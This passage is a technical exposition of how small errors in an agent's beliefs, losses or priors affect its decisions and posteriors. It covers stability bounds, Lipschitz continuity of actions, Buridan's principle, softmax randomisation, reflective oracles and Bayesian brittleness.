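The total variation bound is uninformative when the range of d is infinite. Suppose an agent with squared loss is certain that a quantity is 0, when in truth it has a 1% probability of being 10,000 and is otherwise 0. The total variation and Prokhorov distances between belief and truth are only 0.01, yet the best estimate moves from 0 to 100, and the regret from estimating 0 is 100² = 10,000. Stanca (2023), in *Robust Bayesian Choice*, restates the general case, in which a share 1/n of the probability moves to n². As n grows, that share approaches zero while the best estimate goes to infinity.

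The example comes from *Stable Decision Problems* (Kadane and Chuang, 1978), which studies when an agent can safely act on a rough statement of its beliefs and losses. Let V be a loss function and H an opinion, meaning a probability distribution over the unknown quantity. The agent takes any decision whose expected loss, calculated from an approximate opinion and an approximate loss function, is within ε of the lowest possible. Kadane and Chuang then evaluate the decision with another opinion and loss function, which stand for the truth. Both opinions converge to H in Prokhorov distance, and both loss functions converge uniformly to V. The pair (V, H) is strongly stable if, for every choice of these sequences and near-best decisions, regret vanishes in the limit as the approximations improve and then ε shrinks to zero.

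Squared loss on the whole real line fails this test with every opinion of finite variance. Kadane and Chuang also prove that a bounded loss passes with every opinion if the loss is continuous in the unknown quantity, uniformly across decisions. For instance, squared loss passes if the quantity must lie in a fixed bounded interval.

Kadane and Chuang's 1976 report of the same title gives cases that show the effect of each condition. Absolute error is unbounded but stable with every opinion for which the expected loss is finite. The regret bound suggests why. The losses from two estimates differ by at most the distance between the estimates, so d has a finite range. In the example above, the best estimate under absolute error is the median, which stays at 0.

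Slow growth is not enough, however. In another case, the loss from an underestimate equals the size of the error, while the loss from even a large overestimate is at most 1. If a value 2n above the agent's estimate has probability 1/n, keeping the estimate gives an expected loss of 2 from that value alone, but raising it by 2n gives a total expected loss of at most 1. The agent's regret is therefore at least about 1 even when n is very large. This may happen in problems where the loss from too much caution is limited but the loss from too little is not.

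Jumps in a bounded loss can also cause instability. Suppose 30% of repairs take exactly five hours and a penalty applies to anything longer. An error of one second in the repair times can then move 30% of the probability across the limit. The report's two-decision example is unstable when the probability exactly at the cut-off is large enough to change the decision. Such a shift in probability is large in total variation distance, so the regret bound still holds, but the bound is of little use to someone who can't measure times to the second.

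Instability in this sense also depends on how the distance between distributions is measured. Moving a probability of 0.01 from 0 to 10,000 gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.01 × 10,000 = 100. For squared loss, regret is at most the square of the Wasserstein distance, and here it equals that bound, 10,000. A shift that is small in Wasserstein distance therefore does little harm. In practice, though, relying on a small Wasserstein distance requires a reason to rule out rare, extreme values, and a sample of ordinary cases may not provide one.

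The range of available decisions also matters. Stanca proves that the best attainable expected utility is continuous in the agent's beliefs if every option has bounded, continuous results and the set of options is compact, which roughly means that finitely many options approximate all the rest. Fiechtner and Blanchet show what can go wrong otherwise, using a linear regression with redundant features, where the data leave some combinations of coefficients undetermined. If the coefficients can be any size, a tiny shift in the features allows a model with enormous coefficients to remove all the remaining error, so the worst-case regret jumps from zero to the full mean squared error as soon as δ is positive. Limiting the size of the coefficients removes the jump.

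### Catastrophe and continuity

A finite range can still be too large for the bound to be useful. Suppose a fault in the running example causes a loss of a billion instead of 90. The decision threshold falls to about five in a billion, and an error of one in a million in the agent's probability can lead to a regret of about 1,000, though the agent can gain at most 5 by proceeding. A robustness claim for such an agent depends heavily on how bad we think the worst context is.

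Some people think that some outcomes are too bad for any finite number to represent, which conflicts with the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C, with probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, is exactly as good as B for certain. In the running example, A is proceeding without a fault, B is checking and C is proceeding with a fault, and the gamble is as good as checking when the probability of C is 0.05. Making C worse lowers this probability, but never to zero.

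Stefánsson (2021), in *Continuity and catastrophic risk*, examines the intuition that the threshold should sometimes be zero. Let B be a fantastic future for society, let A be the same future with one extra minute of happy life for one person, and let C be an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Many people would prefer B to any gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. A common reply is that we accept such gambles all the time, for example when we cross a road to pick up a £5 note. Stefánsson finds this reply inconclusive, because the fact that people take such risks doesn't show that refusing them would be irrational.

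His own argument concerns agents who, when there is no risk, want to maximise something continuous, such as lifetime income or social welfare. He ranks the outcomes from worst to best. Such an agent should accept continuity for any three neighbouring outcomes, because they differ so little. It should also accept that if the bad result of a gamble becomes one step worse, some increase in the probability of the good result makes up for it. Starting with the three best outcomes, he applies this trade-off repeatedly, which moves the bad result down one step at a time until it is the worst outcome. The agent still accepts some chance of that outcome in return for the smallest possible improvement.

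Ten outcomes with utilities from 1 to 10 illustrate the steps. For an agent that maximises expected utility, a certain 9 is as good as an even chance of 10 or 8. If the bad result is 7 instead of 8, the probability of 10 must be 2/3 for the gamble to be as good as a certain 9, and if it is 1, the probability must be 8/9. Stefánsson's argument requires only that some probability below 1 is enough at each step and that indifference carries over from one step to the next, so it doesn't depend on these numbers. Earlier arguments of this kind relied on what is essentially the independence axiom, which lets an agent ignore whatever two gambles have in common. Stefánsson rejects that axiom, and his argument doesn't use it.

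Someone can keep the original intuition by denying that the trade-off applies once the bad result is catastrophic. Stefánsson shows that this position is consistent, even with the added rule that the agent will risk catastrophe if and only if the possible gain is large enough. In one version with ten outcomes, only the worst is catastrophic. The agent accepts some chance of it to move from the third-worst outcome to the best, but none to move from the second-best to the best. This position implies that somewhere on a continuous scale, a very small worsening must turn a risk that the agent would accept on some terms into one that it would not accept on any terms.

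Stefánsson's other work finds similar problems with formal versions of the precautionary principle. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2018) proves that two plausible versions are hard to reconcile with any trade-offs between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. In a later paper, Stefánsson argues that lexical utilities, which give avoiding catastrophe absolute priority over lesser goods, permit cycles of choices, lead to paralysis or give extreme importance to the smallest possible difference in value. These are serious drawbacks, though someone whose intuition about extinction is strong enough may be willing to accept them.

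For an agent that refuses all such gambles, there is no Lipschitz bound on the harm from a wrong probability of catastrophe. If the agent believes the probability is zero when it is one in a trillion, it may take a risk that no small gain could justify by its own standards. The regret bound still applies to its ordinary losses, as long as its beliefs about catastrophe are exactly right.

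## Bounding the change in the action

In the running example, the agent has low regret near its decision threshold of 0.05 but still switches actions abruptly there. Whatever the utilities, if an agent picks from a finite list of actions and ever changes its choice, the change is a jump, so its decision function has no Lipschitz constant.

To prove this, suppose the agent takes action a under the context distribution P and a different action under Q. For any t from 0 to 1, the mixture (1 − t)P + tQ is also a context distribution, so the agent takes some action under it. Let t* be the least upper bound of the values of t at which it takes a. Every interval around t* contains values of t at which the agent takes a and values at which it takes another action. The total variation distance between two mixtures is the difference in t times the distance between P and Q, so mixtures that lead to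 different actions can be arbitrarily close together. But two different actions on a finite list are always at least some fixed distance apart, so the decision function is not continuous at the mixture given by t*. A continuous function from all context distributions to a finite set of actions must therefore be constant, and so must a Lipschitz function, because every Lipschitz function is continuous.

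If we cut the path from P to Q into n equal steps, each step has a length of at most 1/n, and the action changes in at least one of them. If we count a change of action as 1, the ratio of the change in action to the length of that step is at least n. This holds for every n, so there is no finite Lipschitz constant.

The proof doesn't use utility, so it also covers agents that follow a rule of thumb or guard against the worst case. It assumes that the agent could hold every belief along the path. If the agent's instruments only give it beliefs below 0.04 or above 0.06, the action changes by 1 over a distance of at least 0.02, so the Lipschitz constant is at most 50.

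### Buridan's principle

Physical systems are usually continuous. Lamport (2012) argues in *Buridan's Principle* that such a system can't make a discrete choice within any fixed time limit if its input varies continuously. The principle is named after Buridan's ass, a donkey that starves between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

Suppose the bales are at positions 0 and 1 on a line, and let A(x) be the donkey's position after some fixed time if it starts at x. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so A(0) = 0 and A(1) = 1. If A is continuous, it takes every value in between, so there is a range of starting points from which the donkey reaches neither bale in that time. This is true for any length of time, including one long enough for the donkey to starve.

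Lamport's modern example is a driver at an unguarded railway crossing. When the train comes, a car that arrived early enough will have crossed, and one that arrived late enough will still be waiting. By continuity, a car that arrived at some time in between will be on the track.

Lamport rejects the usual objection that the driver could follow a default rule, such as stopping whenever it is unclear whether there is time to cross. The driver would then have to decide whether it is unclear, which is another discrete decision based on a continuous input. In the running example, suppose the agent checks by default whenever its belief is within 0.001 of the threshold. It already checks above 0.05, so the rule moves the threshold to 0.049, and beliefs very close to 0.049 become the hard cases. The same reply applies to any such rule because the argument relies only on continuity, not on how the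 agent decides.

Lamport also considers noise, such as vibration. Noise prevents anyone from deliberately balancing a ball on a knife edge, but if the ball lands at a random position, a vibration is as likely to keep it up as to knock it off. Deciding in advance avoids the problem, but a driver who always waits will sometimes wait an hour for a train.

The regret bound doesn't cover this kind of failure, because it assumes that the agent completes one of the actions. Near the threshold the two actions are nearly equally good, and the driver might be safe crossing or waiting, but doing neither in time is dangerous.

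Engineers encountered the problem in arbiters, circuits that make a discrete decision about a continuous input, such as whether another device has just sent a signal. If 0 volts stands for 0 and 5 volts for 1, an undecided arbiter may put out 2.5 volts, which some circuits read as 0 and others as 1. With good design, the probability that an arbiter is still undecided falls exponentially with time, so a short extra wait makes failure very unlikely. Most steps in a computer avoid the problem because the voltages for 0 and 1 lie in separate ranges. A program that compares a stored probability with 0.05 will therefore finish on time. Buridan's principle matters more when an agent must classify a continuous signal before a deadline. Lamport leaves open whether it causes real accidents at railway crossings.

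### Beliefs far from the threshold

Away from the threshold, the action doesn't change at all, and we can calculate how large a perturbation it withstands. Suppose action a is best and leads a rival, b, by g in expected utility. Let R be the range of the difference in utility between them over all contexts. A perturbation with total variation distance δ changes the expected difference by at most R × δ, so a stays ahead of b as long as

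δ < g / R.

At p = 0.03, proceeding is worth 7 and checking is worth 5, so the gap is 2. The range is 100, so the action stays the same for any perturbation smaller than 2/100 = 0.02. This bound is exact, since the threshold is 0.02 away. A certificate is a proved statement that an output does not change within a stated distance. Certificates for neural networks that classify images use the same idea, with a margin between scores instead of the gap.

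The certificate also implies zero regret when the true distribution lies within the stated distance of the agent's beliefs. If the agent believes p is 0.03 and it is really 0.045, the regret bound allows a loss of 1.5, but the agent loses nothing because proceeding is still the best action.

With several rivals, we need to check each one. A rival that is 2 behind with a range of 100 can't overtake within a distance of 0.02, but one that is 3 behind with a range of 300 might overtake at 0.01. So the rival that limits the certificate may not be the runner-up. Using the smallest gap with the largest range is always safe, but may give a smaller distance than necessary.

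For Wasserstein distance, we replace R with the Lipschitz constant of the difference in utility. In the earlier example with minor and major faults, proceeding is worth 3.6 more than checking, and this difference changes by 10 per hour of repair time. Proceeding therefore stays best for any shift of less than 0.36 hours. This bound covers the slower tool that adds 0.001 hours to every task, which no total variation certificate could cover because the total variation distance between the old and new repair times is 1.

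If we know only that each action's estimated value is off by at most e, the leader could lose e while a rival gains e, so the choice is sure to stay the same only if e is less than half the gap between them. *A variational framework for modal estimation* (2026) extends this rule to a continuous range of options in the proof of a lemma. If the best option beats every option more than a distance ρ away by at least m, and every value is off by less than m/2, then the new best option is within ρ of the old one. Bounding each value separately can understate how far the probabilities can move before the choice changes. At p = 0.03, this method guarantees the same choice only within a distance of 0.01, because it allows for a change in the value of checking, even though that value is always 5.

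### The share of decisions that change

Certificates shrink to zero at the threshold, but an agent that makes many decisions may rarely be close to it. Suppose the agent looks after many systems whose fault probabilities p are spread evenly from 0 to 0.1. The gap for each system is |5 − 100p|, so the gaps are spread evenly from 0 to 5. A perturbation of 0.001 in the agent's beliefs changes the difference between the two actions by at most 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. Only decisions with a gap of 0.1 or less can flip, which is 0.1/5 = 2% of the total. If the agent overestimates every probability by 0.001, only the 1% of decisions with p between 0.049 and 0.05 flip.

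The general version needs a margin condition, which limits how many decisions are close calls. For some numbers C and α, the share of decisions with a gap of at most g must be no more than C × g^α for every g above zero. The share of decisions that a perturbation of δ changes is then at most C × (Rδ)^α. In the example, C is 0.2 and α is 1, so the share is at most 20δ. This is a Lipschitz bound on the share of changed decisions, even though no single decision has one. If α is 1/2, close calls are more common, and the perturbation has to be a hundred times smaller to cut the bound to a tenth.

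The decisions that flip are also the ones where the agent loses least by flipping. If the original beliefs were correct, the agent loses exactly the decision's gap each time one flips, and that gap is at most 0.1. Averaged over all the agent's decisions, the loss is at most 0.001.

The margin condition depends on which decisions reach the agent. If a simple rule handles the clear cases and passes the agent only systems with p between 0.045 and 0.055, the gaps run from 0 to 0.5, and the same perturbation can flip 20% of the agent's decisions. A share measured before the rule was introduced would therefore be much too low.

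### Actions on a sliding scale

An agent can also avoid jumps by choosing from a continuous range of actions. Suppose it chooses how thorough a check to make, from x = 0 (proceed at once) to x = 1 (a full check). Let its utility be 10 − 5x² in the routine context and −90 + 190x − 95x² if there is a fault, which matches the original table at both ends. The best choice is

x = 19p / (1 + 18p).

This equals 0.5 when p = 0.05. As p goes from 0.049 to 0.051, x rises only from about 0.495 to 0.505.

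The choice moves gradually because utility is strongly concave in x, meaning that its slope with respect to x falls everywhere at a rate of at least some positive number μ. Let G be the steepest slope, up or down, in any context. A lemma in *Contextual Decision Making* shows that the best actions under two context distributions P and Q then differ by at most

(2G / μ) × total variation distance between P and Q.

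The lemma covers actions with any number of dimensions. For one dimension, the proof goes as follows. Let x_P and x_Q be the best actions, and suppose x_Q is larger by D. (If it is smaller, the same steps work in mirror image.)

1. Under P, the slope of expected utility at x_P is zero or negative, because otherwise a slightly larger x would be better.
2. Under Q, the slope at x_Q is zero or positive, because otherwise a slightly smaller x would be better.
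3. The slope falls by at least μD between x_P and x_Q, so under Q it is at least μD at x_P.
4. The slopes at x_P under P and Q therefore differ by at least μD.
5. Both are averages of the same function of the context, which lies between −G and G, so they differ by at most 2G times the total variation distance.
6. Dividing by μ gives the bound on D.

In the example, μ is 10 and G is 190, so the Lipschitz constant is at most 38. The best x actually changes by at most 19 per unit of p, a rate it reaches at p = 0. The bound is twice as large because step 5 allows for slopes from −190 to 190, but the slopes in the two contexts differ by at most 190 at any given x. Using this maximum difference instead of 2G gives 190/10 = 19, which is exact.

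*Contextual Decision Making* applies the lemma to agents that use a generative model to learn their probabilities from data. Here P is the true distribution and Q is the learned one.

The bound requires curvature as well as a continuous range of actions. If a partial check were worth exactly its share of a full one, utility would be a straight line in x, and the best choice would still jump from 0 to 1 at p = 0.05. Compromises must be better than the average of the extremes. Lamport notes that someone who can't decide between chocolate and vanilla ice cream can have half of each, but a driver who stops halfway across a railway crossing is worse off than one who crosses or waits.

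### Randomised choice

If no action lies between the two on offer, the agent can still choose between them at random and gradually change the probability of choosing each. Expected utility is linear in these probabilities, so the agent's objective again needs another source of curvature. *Near-Optimal Regret for Distributed Adversarial Bandits* (2026) includes a lemma about an agent that subtracts a penalty from its expected utility, where the penalty is strongly convex in the probabilities with constant μ. The probabilities it chooses are then Lipschitz in the values of the actions, with constant 1/μ if we measure both by Euclidean distance.

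The best-known rule of this kind is softmax, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(expected utility / T). The temperature, T, controls how random the choice is. With two actions, if proceeding leads checking by Δ, the agent proceeds with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/T)).

The probability of proceeding rises fastest when the two actions are tied, where its slope in Δ is 1/(4T). Since Δ changes by at most R per unit of total variation, the probability changes by at most R/(4T) per unit. However, the agent sometimes takes the worse action. When the better action leads by Δ, the agent loses Δ / (1 + exp(Δ/T)) on average, which is never more than about 0.28T. The loss is largest at a lead of about 1.28T, which is large enough to matter but too small for the agent to choose the better action reliably.

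In the running example, R is 100, so the steepest possible slope is 25 at T = 1 and 1 at T = 25. The table treats the agent's beliefs as correct.

| Belief p | Lead of proceeding | Chance of proceeding, T = 1 | Loss, T = 1 | Chance of proceeding, T = 25 | Loss, T = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 | 98.2% | 0.07 | 54.0% | 1.84 |
| 0.049 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.05 | 50.1% | 0.05 |
| 0.051 | −0.1 | 47.5% | 0.05 | 49.9% | 0.05 |
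| 0.10 | −5 | 0.7% | 0.03 | 45.0% | 2.25 |
| 0.37 | −32 | 0.0% | 0.00 | 21.8% | 6.96 |
| 1 | −95 | 0.0% | 0.00 | 2.2% | 2.08 |

At T = 1, the agent almost always takes the best action, except close to the threshold. At T = 25, its behaviour changes very gradually, but its choice is close to 50/50 at p = 0.01. It also proceeds about once in 45 times even when it is certain of a fault. If its beliefs are also wrong, we can add 0.28T to the regret bound.

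No temperature makes both the slope and the loss small, because the product of their limits is always about 0.07R, or 7 in this example. Other ways of randomising can't do much better. Suppose a rule changes the probability of an action by at most s for each unit change in its lead. At a tie, one of the two actions has a probability of at least 1/2. When that action is behind by x, the agent still takes it with a probability of at least 1/2 − sx, so the average loss is at least x(1/2 − sx). At x = 1/(4s), this is 1/(16s). For any rule with the same slope as softmax, s = 1/(4T), the average loss can therefore reach at least 0.25T, provided that either action can fall behind by T.

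For more than two actions, a lemma in Tao and Xu (2026), *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution*, bounds the total variation distance that softmax-type probabilities can move. The bound is 1/(2T) times the largest change in any action's value, however many actions there are. Adding the same amount to every value doesn't change softmax probabilities, so we can centre the changes around zero, which again gives a slope of at most R/(4T). The possible loss does grow with the number of actions, because many poor actions can together have a large probability. With a thousand actions, the loss can reach about 4.4T.

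When costs vary widely in size, a fixed temperature may be too high for some decisions and too low for others. *Courcelle's Theorem for Lipschitz Continuity* (2025) uses a randomised choice that adapts to the size of the lowest cost. The average cost of this choice is at most 1 + ε times the lowest available, and its probabilities still change gradually in total variation.

Randomising makes the frequencies of actions stable, but not each individual action. Suppose an auditor runs the agent twice at T = 1, with a belief of 0.049 and then 0.051. If both runs use the same random number, the actions differ in 5% of cases. If each run draws its own random number, they differ about half the time, as they would even if the belief had stayed the same.

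### Agents that predict each other

In *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* (2017), Garrabrant treats continuity as a condition that a theory of agents should meet. Each agent observes one other agent and then takes one of two actions, possibly at random. Its policy gives the probability of taking the first action for each agent it might observe. Garrabrant wants every policy to be continuous and a small change in an agent to produce only a small change in its policy. There should also be an agent for every continuous policy. The question is whether there is a space of agents X with a continuous map onto the set of continuous functions from X to [0, 1].

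Agents that can't randomise lead to a contradiction. Suppose an agent's policy is to do the opposite of what the agent it observes does when observing itself. If it observes itself, it has to do the opposite of what it does. If it can randomise, the policy turns the probability q of an action into 1 − q, so q = 0.5 satisfies the policy. Any other continuous rule that turns q into a probability also leaves some value of q unchanged, by the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

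One commenter on the post objects that continuous policies rule out perfect play in matching pennies. In this game, two players each choose heads or tails, and the first player wins if the choices match. Against an opponent who plays heads with probability q, the first player should always play heads if q is above 0.5 and tails if it is below. The best policy therefore jumps at q = 0.5, the same kind of jump as in the running example. The objection is correct, but the shortfall can be tiny, because continuity alone doesn't limit how steeply a policy can change. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, a softmax player with T = 0.01 averages at most 0.0028 less per game than a perfect player.

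In the same discussion, David Simmons proved, after correcting a first attempt, that no such X exists under a stricter condition, where we measure distances between agents and require continuity to be uniform on bounded sets. Roughly, a single limit on steepness would then have to cover every agent's policy in a region, but some allowed policy is always steeper. A later post, *Scott Garrabrant's problem on recovering Brouwer as a corollary of Lawvere*, announces a proof from the standard axioms of set theory that the original question also has a negative answer.

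Another approach keeps perfect play and gives up continuity at the threshold. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes an oracle that programs can query to find out whether a program M returns 1 with a probability above p. The oracle returns 1 if the probability is above p and 0 if it is below, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p. M may itself query the oracle, so a program can check whether its own probability of returning 1 is above 0.5 and then return the opposite of the oracle's answer. The oracle answers this query with a fair coin toss, so the program returns 1 with a probability of exactly 0.5, where random answers are allowed.

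An agent can make its choice with one such query. Fallenstein and colleagues rescale utilities to run from 0 to 1 and define a program that returns 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, where u₁ and u₀ are the utilities of actions 1 and 0. The agent asks whether this probability is above 1/2. In the running example, where action 1 is to proceed, the probability is (1.05 − p)/2, which is above 1/2 exactly when p is below 0.05. The agent always proceeds below this threshold and checks above it, and it may randomise only at 0.05. It loses no expected utility, but its decision function has no Lipschitz constant because it jumps at the threshold.

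An agent on its own can choose between tied options with any probabilities, but in matching pennies the only consistent answer is for both players to choose heads half the time. More generally, Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and that for each equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that produces it. To show that reflective oracles exist, they allow any probability from 0 to 1 at a tie. This fills in the jump from 0 to 1, so they can use an extension of Kakutani's theorem, which generalises Brouwer's theorem to functions that permit a set of outputs for each input.

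*Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (2017) uses these oracles to answer a version of Garrabrant's question in which computability relative to the oracle replaces continuity. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025) extends the approach to agents that must learn about an unknown environment containing other agents, and shows that they converge to approximate Nash equilibria.

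No ordinary program can act as a reflective oracle, but a program can approximate one. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, notes that some reflective oracles are limit computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of estimates that converge to the oracle's answer probabilities. The definition sets no computable limit on how long this takes, so an agent that relied on these estimates could not be sure of having the right answer by any fixed deadline. This is much like the problem Lamport describes.

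## Allowing for evidence: how updating magnifies small errors

The bounds so far apply to the probabilities an agent holds when it acts. Many agents reach those probabilities by updating a prior, the probabilities they held before seeing the evidence. A small error in the prior can become a much larger error after updating.

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update. Let ℓ(c) be the likelihood of context c, meaning the probability of the evidence if c is the true context. The posterior, or updated probability, of c is

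ℓ(c) · P(c) / Z, where Z = Σ ℓ(c) · P(c), summed over every context c.

Z is the probability that the prior gives to the evidence. For measurements on a continuous scale, ℓ and Z are probability densities.

Suppose a fault has a prior probability of 0.010, and an alarm sounds with probability 0.9 if there is a fault and 0.01 if there isn't. Then Z, the probability of an alarm, is 0.009 + 0.0099 = 0.0189, and the posterior probability of a fault after an alarm is 0.009/0.0189 = 0.476. With a prior of 0.012, the posterior is 0.522. A difference of 0.002 between the priors has become a difference of 0.046 between the posteriors, which is 23 times as large.

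If the alarm stays silent, the same difference shrinks to 0.0002. An alarm magnifies the difference but is far less common than silence, so the average change over both outcomes is only about 0.001.

In this example the agent should check after an alarm with either prior, so the error does no harm. An error can do harm when the prior is near 0.0006, because the posterior after an alarm is then close to the decision threshold of 0.05. Suppose the agent's prior is 0.0005 but faults occur at a rate of 0.0007. After an alarm, the agent's posterior is 0.043, so it proceeds without checking. The correct posterior is 0.059, and the agent's regret is 0.93. Without an alarm to update on, an error of 0.0002 in the prior could have led to a regret of at most 0.02.

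The regret averaged over all tasks is still only 0.01, because the alarm sounds in about 1% of them. We can explain this with the earlier regret bound by treating each rule from observations to actions as one action, and each pair of context and observation as one context. When the likelihoods are correct, the distributions of these pairs are exactly as far apart in total variation as the two priors. The bound therefore applies to the average regret, with the range taken over all the pairs, however much a rare observation magnifies the error. But the expected regret once the alarm has sounded can be much larger than this average.

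### A Lipschitz bound on the posterior

Sprungk (2020), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, proves that the posterior is a locally Lipschitz function of the prior:

distance between posteriors ≤ (2 / Z) × distance between priors,

with both distances in total variation. "Locally" means that the constant depends on the prior we start from, through Z. The likelihoods must not exceed 1. Multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change the posterior, so we can divide them by the largest, 0.9. This raises Z to 0.021 and gives a constant of 95. The bound on the change in the example is then 0.19, about four times the actual 0.046.

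For a finite list of contexts, a short argument halves the constant. Let P and Q be the priors, and let Z and Z′ be the probabilities they assign to the evidence, where Z is the larger.

1. The total variation distance between the posteriors is the amount by which the first exceeds the second, summed over the contexts where it does.
2. In such a context, the first posterior is ℓ(c)P(c)/Z. The second is ℓ(c)Q(c)/Z′, which is at least ℓ(c)Q(c)/Z.
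3. The excess is therefore at most ℓ(c)(P(c) − Q(c))/Z. Since ℓ(c) is at most 1, this is at most (P(c) − Q(c))/Z.
4. The sum of these is at most the distance between the priors divided by Z.

In the example, this gives 0.087. No smaller multiple of 1/Z works in general. Sprungk cites a 1986 result by Diaconis and Freedman that 1/Z is the exact worst-case rate for very small changes when the prior gives each individual context zero probability.

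Dividing by the largest likelihood also shows which evidence makes an agent sensitive to small errors. An alarm at exactly 14:03:07 is very improbable, but if that time is equally improbable in every context, the division cancels out the improbability. After the division, Z is small only when the contexts that explain the evidence well had little prior probability, and surprising evidence magnifies errors in this sense.

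Cvetković and Lie (2025), in *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*, add a bound from below. The upper bound shows that sensitivity can rise as Z falls, and they argue from the lower bound that in general it will. Their bounds put the change in the example between 0.022 and 0.130. The lower bound is

(m / Z) × | distance between priors − |Z′ − Z| / (2Z′) |,

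where m is the smallest likelihood. Since Z is an average of likelihoods, m/Z is never more than 1. The lower bound therefore proves magnification only if the two priors give the evidence different probabilities, as they do here. If Z and Z′ are equal, it is never larger than the original error.

A Wasserstein version also requires that the ground distance between contexts have a maximum, D, and that the likelihood be a Lipschitz function of the context, with constant K. Sprungk then bounds the distance between posteriors by ((1 + DK)/Z)² times the distance between priors, where Z is the smaller of the two values.

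To see why the likelihood must change gradually, suppose 1% of tasks need a five-hour repair and the rest need none. An alarm sounds with probability 0.9 for repairs longer than five hours and 0.01 for everything else. Hearing the alarm then leaves the probability that a task needs repair at 1%. If the repair takes 5.001 hours instead, the alarm raises that probability to 48%. The priors are 0.00001 hours apart in Wasserstein distance, but the posteriors are about 2.3 hours apart. When the likelihood is continuous but has no Lipschitz constant, the posteriors still converge as the priors do, though at no guaranteed rate.

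The likelihood can be wrong too. If the alarm's false-positive rate is 0.012 instead of 0.01, the posterior falls from 0.476 to 0.431, almost as large a change as the error in the prior caused. Sprungk's bound for this case is 1/Z times the average error in the log-likelihood, weighted by the prior. Here the bound is 8.6, which is useless because total variation never exceeds 1.

### When more evidence helps

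To see whether plenty of evidence makes an agent depend less on its prior, suppose the agent hears several alarms that are independent given the context. The table shows the posterior probability of a fault for three priors.

| Alarms | Prior 0.010 | Prior 0.012 | Difference between these two | Prior 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.476 | 0.522 | 0.046 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.990 | 0.002 | 0 |
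| 3 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.00002 | 0 |

As alarms accumulate, priors of 0.010 and 0.012 soon lead to nearly the same posterior. But a prior of zero is only 0.010 away from the prior of 0.010 in total variation, and no number of alarms will raise it. After three alarms, the posteriors from zero and 0.010 are about as far apart as they can be. The Lipschitz constant has to cover this change in the prior as well as the harmless one from 0.010 to 0.012.

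A similar argument resolves an apparent conflict with the Bernstein-von Mises theorem. Under suitable conditions, the theorem guarantees that the posterior concentrates around the truth as data accumulate, for any prior that doesn't exclude the truth. When contexts vary continuously, a tiny change to the prior can exclude the truth. Suppose an agent is estimating a fault rate that is really 0.04, with a prior spread evenly from 0 to 1. If we move the prior probability between 0.039 and 0.041 to the point 0.041, the prior changes by only 0.000002 in Wasserstein distance. With unlimited data, the posterior then settles at 0.041 instead of 0.04, a change 500 times as large.

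Sprungk uses perturbations of this kind to show that no single Lipschitz constant can hold for all amounts of data. However, the error can be small even when the ratio is large. In this example, the estimated value of proceeding is wrong by just 0.1. A narrower window would increase the ratio further but leave the posterior closer to the truth.

Ordinary computation can accidentally assign the truth zero probability. An agent that stores probabilities to two decimal places will round 0.004 to zero, and no alarm can then raise it. The error is small in total variation, but the KL divergence of the original prior from the rounded one is infinite. Sprungk's bound for KL uses the sum of the divergences in both directions, so it doesn't treat this rounding as a small change.

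Owhadi and Scovel (2016), in *Qualitative Robustness in Bayesian Inference*, raise this problem for agents that use each posterior as the next prior. Such agents often approximate the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of random sampling methods. Analyses of these methods usually measure the error in total variation, but a small error by that measure doesn't in general guarantee that later posteriors will be accurate. A small error in KL does guarantee this for a finite amount of data, but it requires tracking probability densities, which takes a great deal of computation when there are many unknown quantities.

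### Bayesian brittleness

Perturbing the likelihood can have larger effects. Suppose a sensor gives a reading between 0 and 1 to nine decimal places, and the agent's model makes every reading equally likely with or without a fault. A reading of 0.5 then leaves the probability of a fault at 0.01. Suppose we now change the model so that, when there is no fault, the sensor never gives a reading within half a millionth of 0.5. This changes the model's predictions for the no-fault context by only one millionth in total variation, but after a reading of 0.5 the agent is certain that there is a fault. If we make the same change to the fault context instead, the agent is certain that there is no fault.

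In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2015), Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan prove a general result of this kind. They consider an agent that estimates a quantity, such as the mean of an unknown distribution, from data measured to a finite resolution. The agent has a model, which gives a distribution of data for each value of a parameter, and a prior over the parameter. They allow each of the model's distributions to change by up to α, in either total variation or Prokhorov distance.

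Their theorem requires that the probability of any one reading shrinks uniformly to zero as the resolution becomes finer. Most standard models of continuous data meet this condition. When a model does, for every α, however small, there is a resolution beyond which the posterior estimates of the perturbed models span at least the whole range of values that the original prior allowed, for every possible set of data and any number of data points.

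Owhadi and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with an agent who estimates the mean of an unknown distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 from one observation at 0.5. The parameter θ also runs from 0 to 1, and higher values put more of the distribution near 1. In the original model, the posterior estimate is 0.5. The perturbed model multiplies the density in a tiny window around 0.5 by a billionth, unless θ is at least 0.999. Almost all the posterior probability is then on these high values of θ, so the estimate is close to 1. Exempting only the lowest values of θ instead moves the estimate close to 0.

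A second theorem concerns partly specified priors. Suppose an analyst specifies only that the unknown mean is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The prior estimate of the mean is then 0.5. After a single observation recorded to within a billionth, some prior that fits this description gives a posterior estimate of at least 0.99. Specifying more of the prior helps if the resolution stays fixed. If the analyst specifies the first five moments (the averages of the quantity's first five powers) instead of just the mean, the theorem no longer guarantees such an extreme estimate.

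### Is brittleness a real problem?

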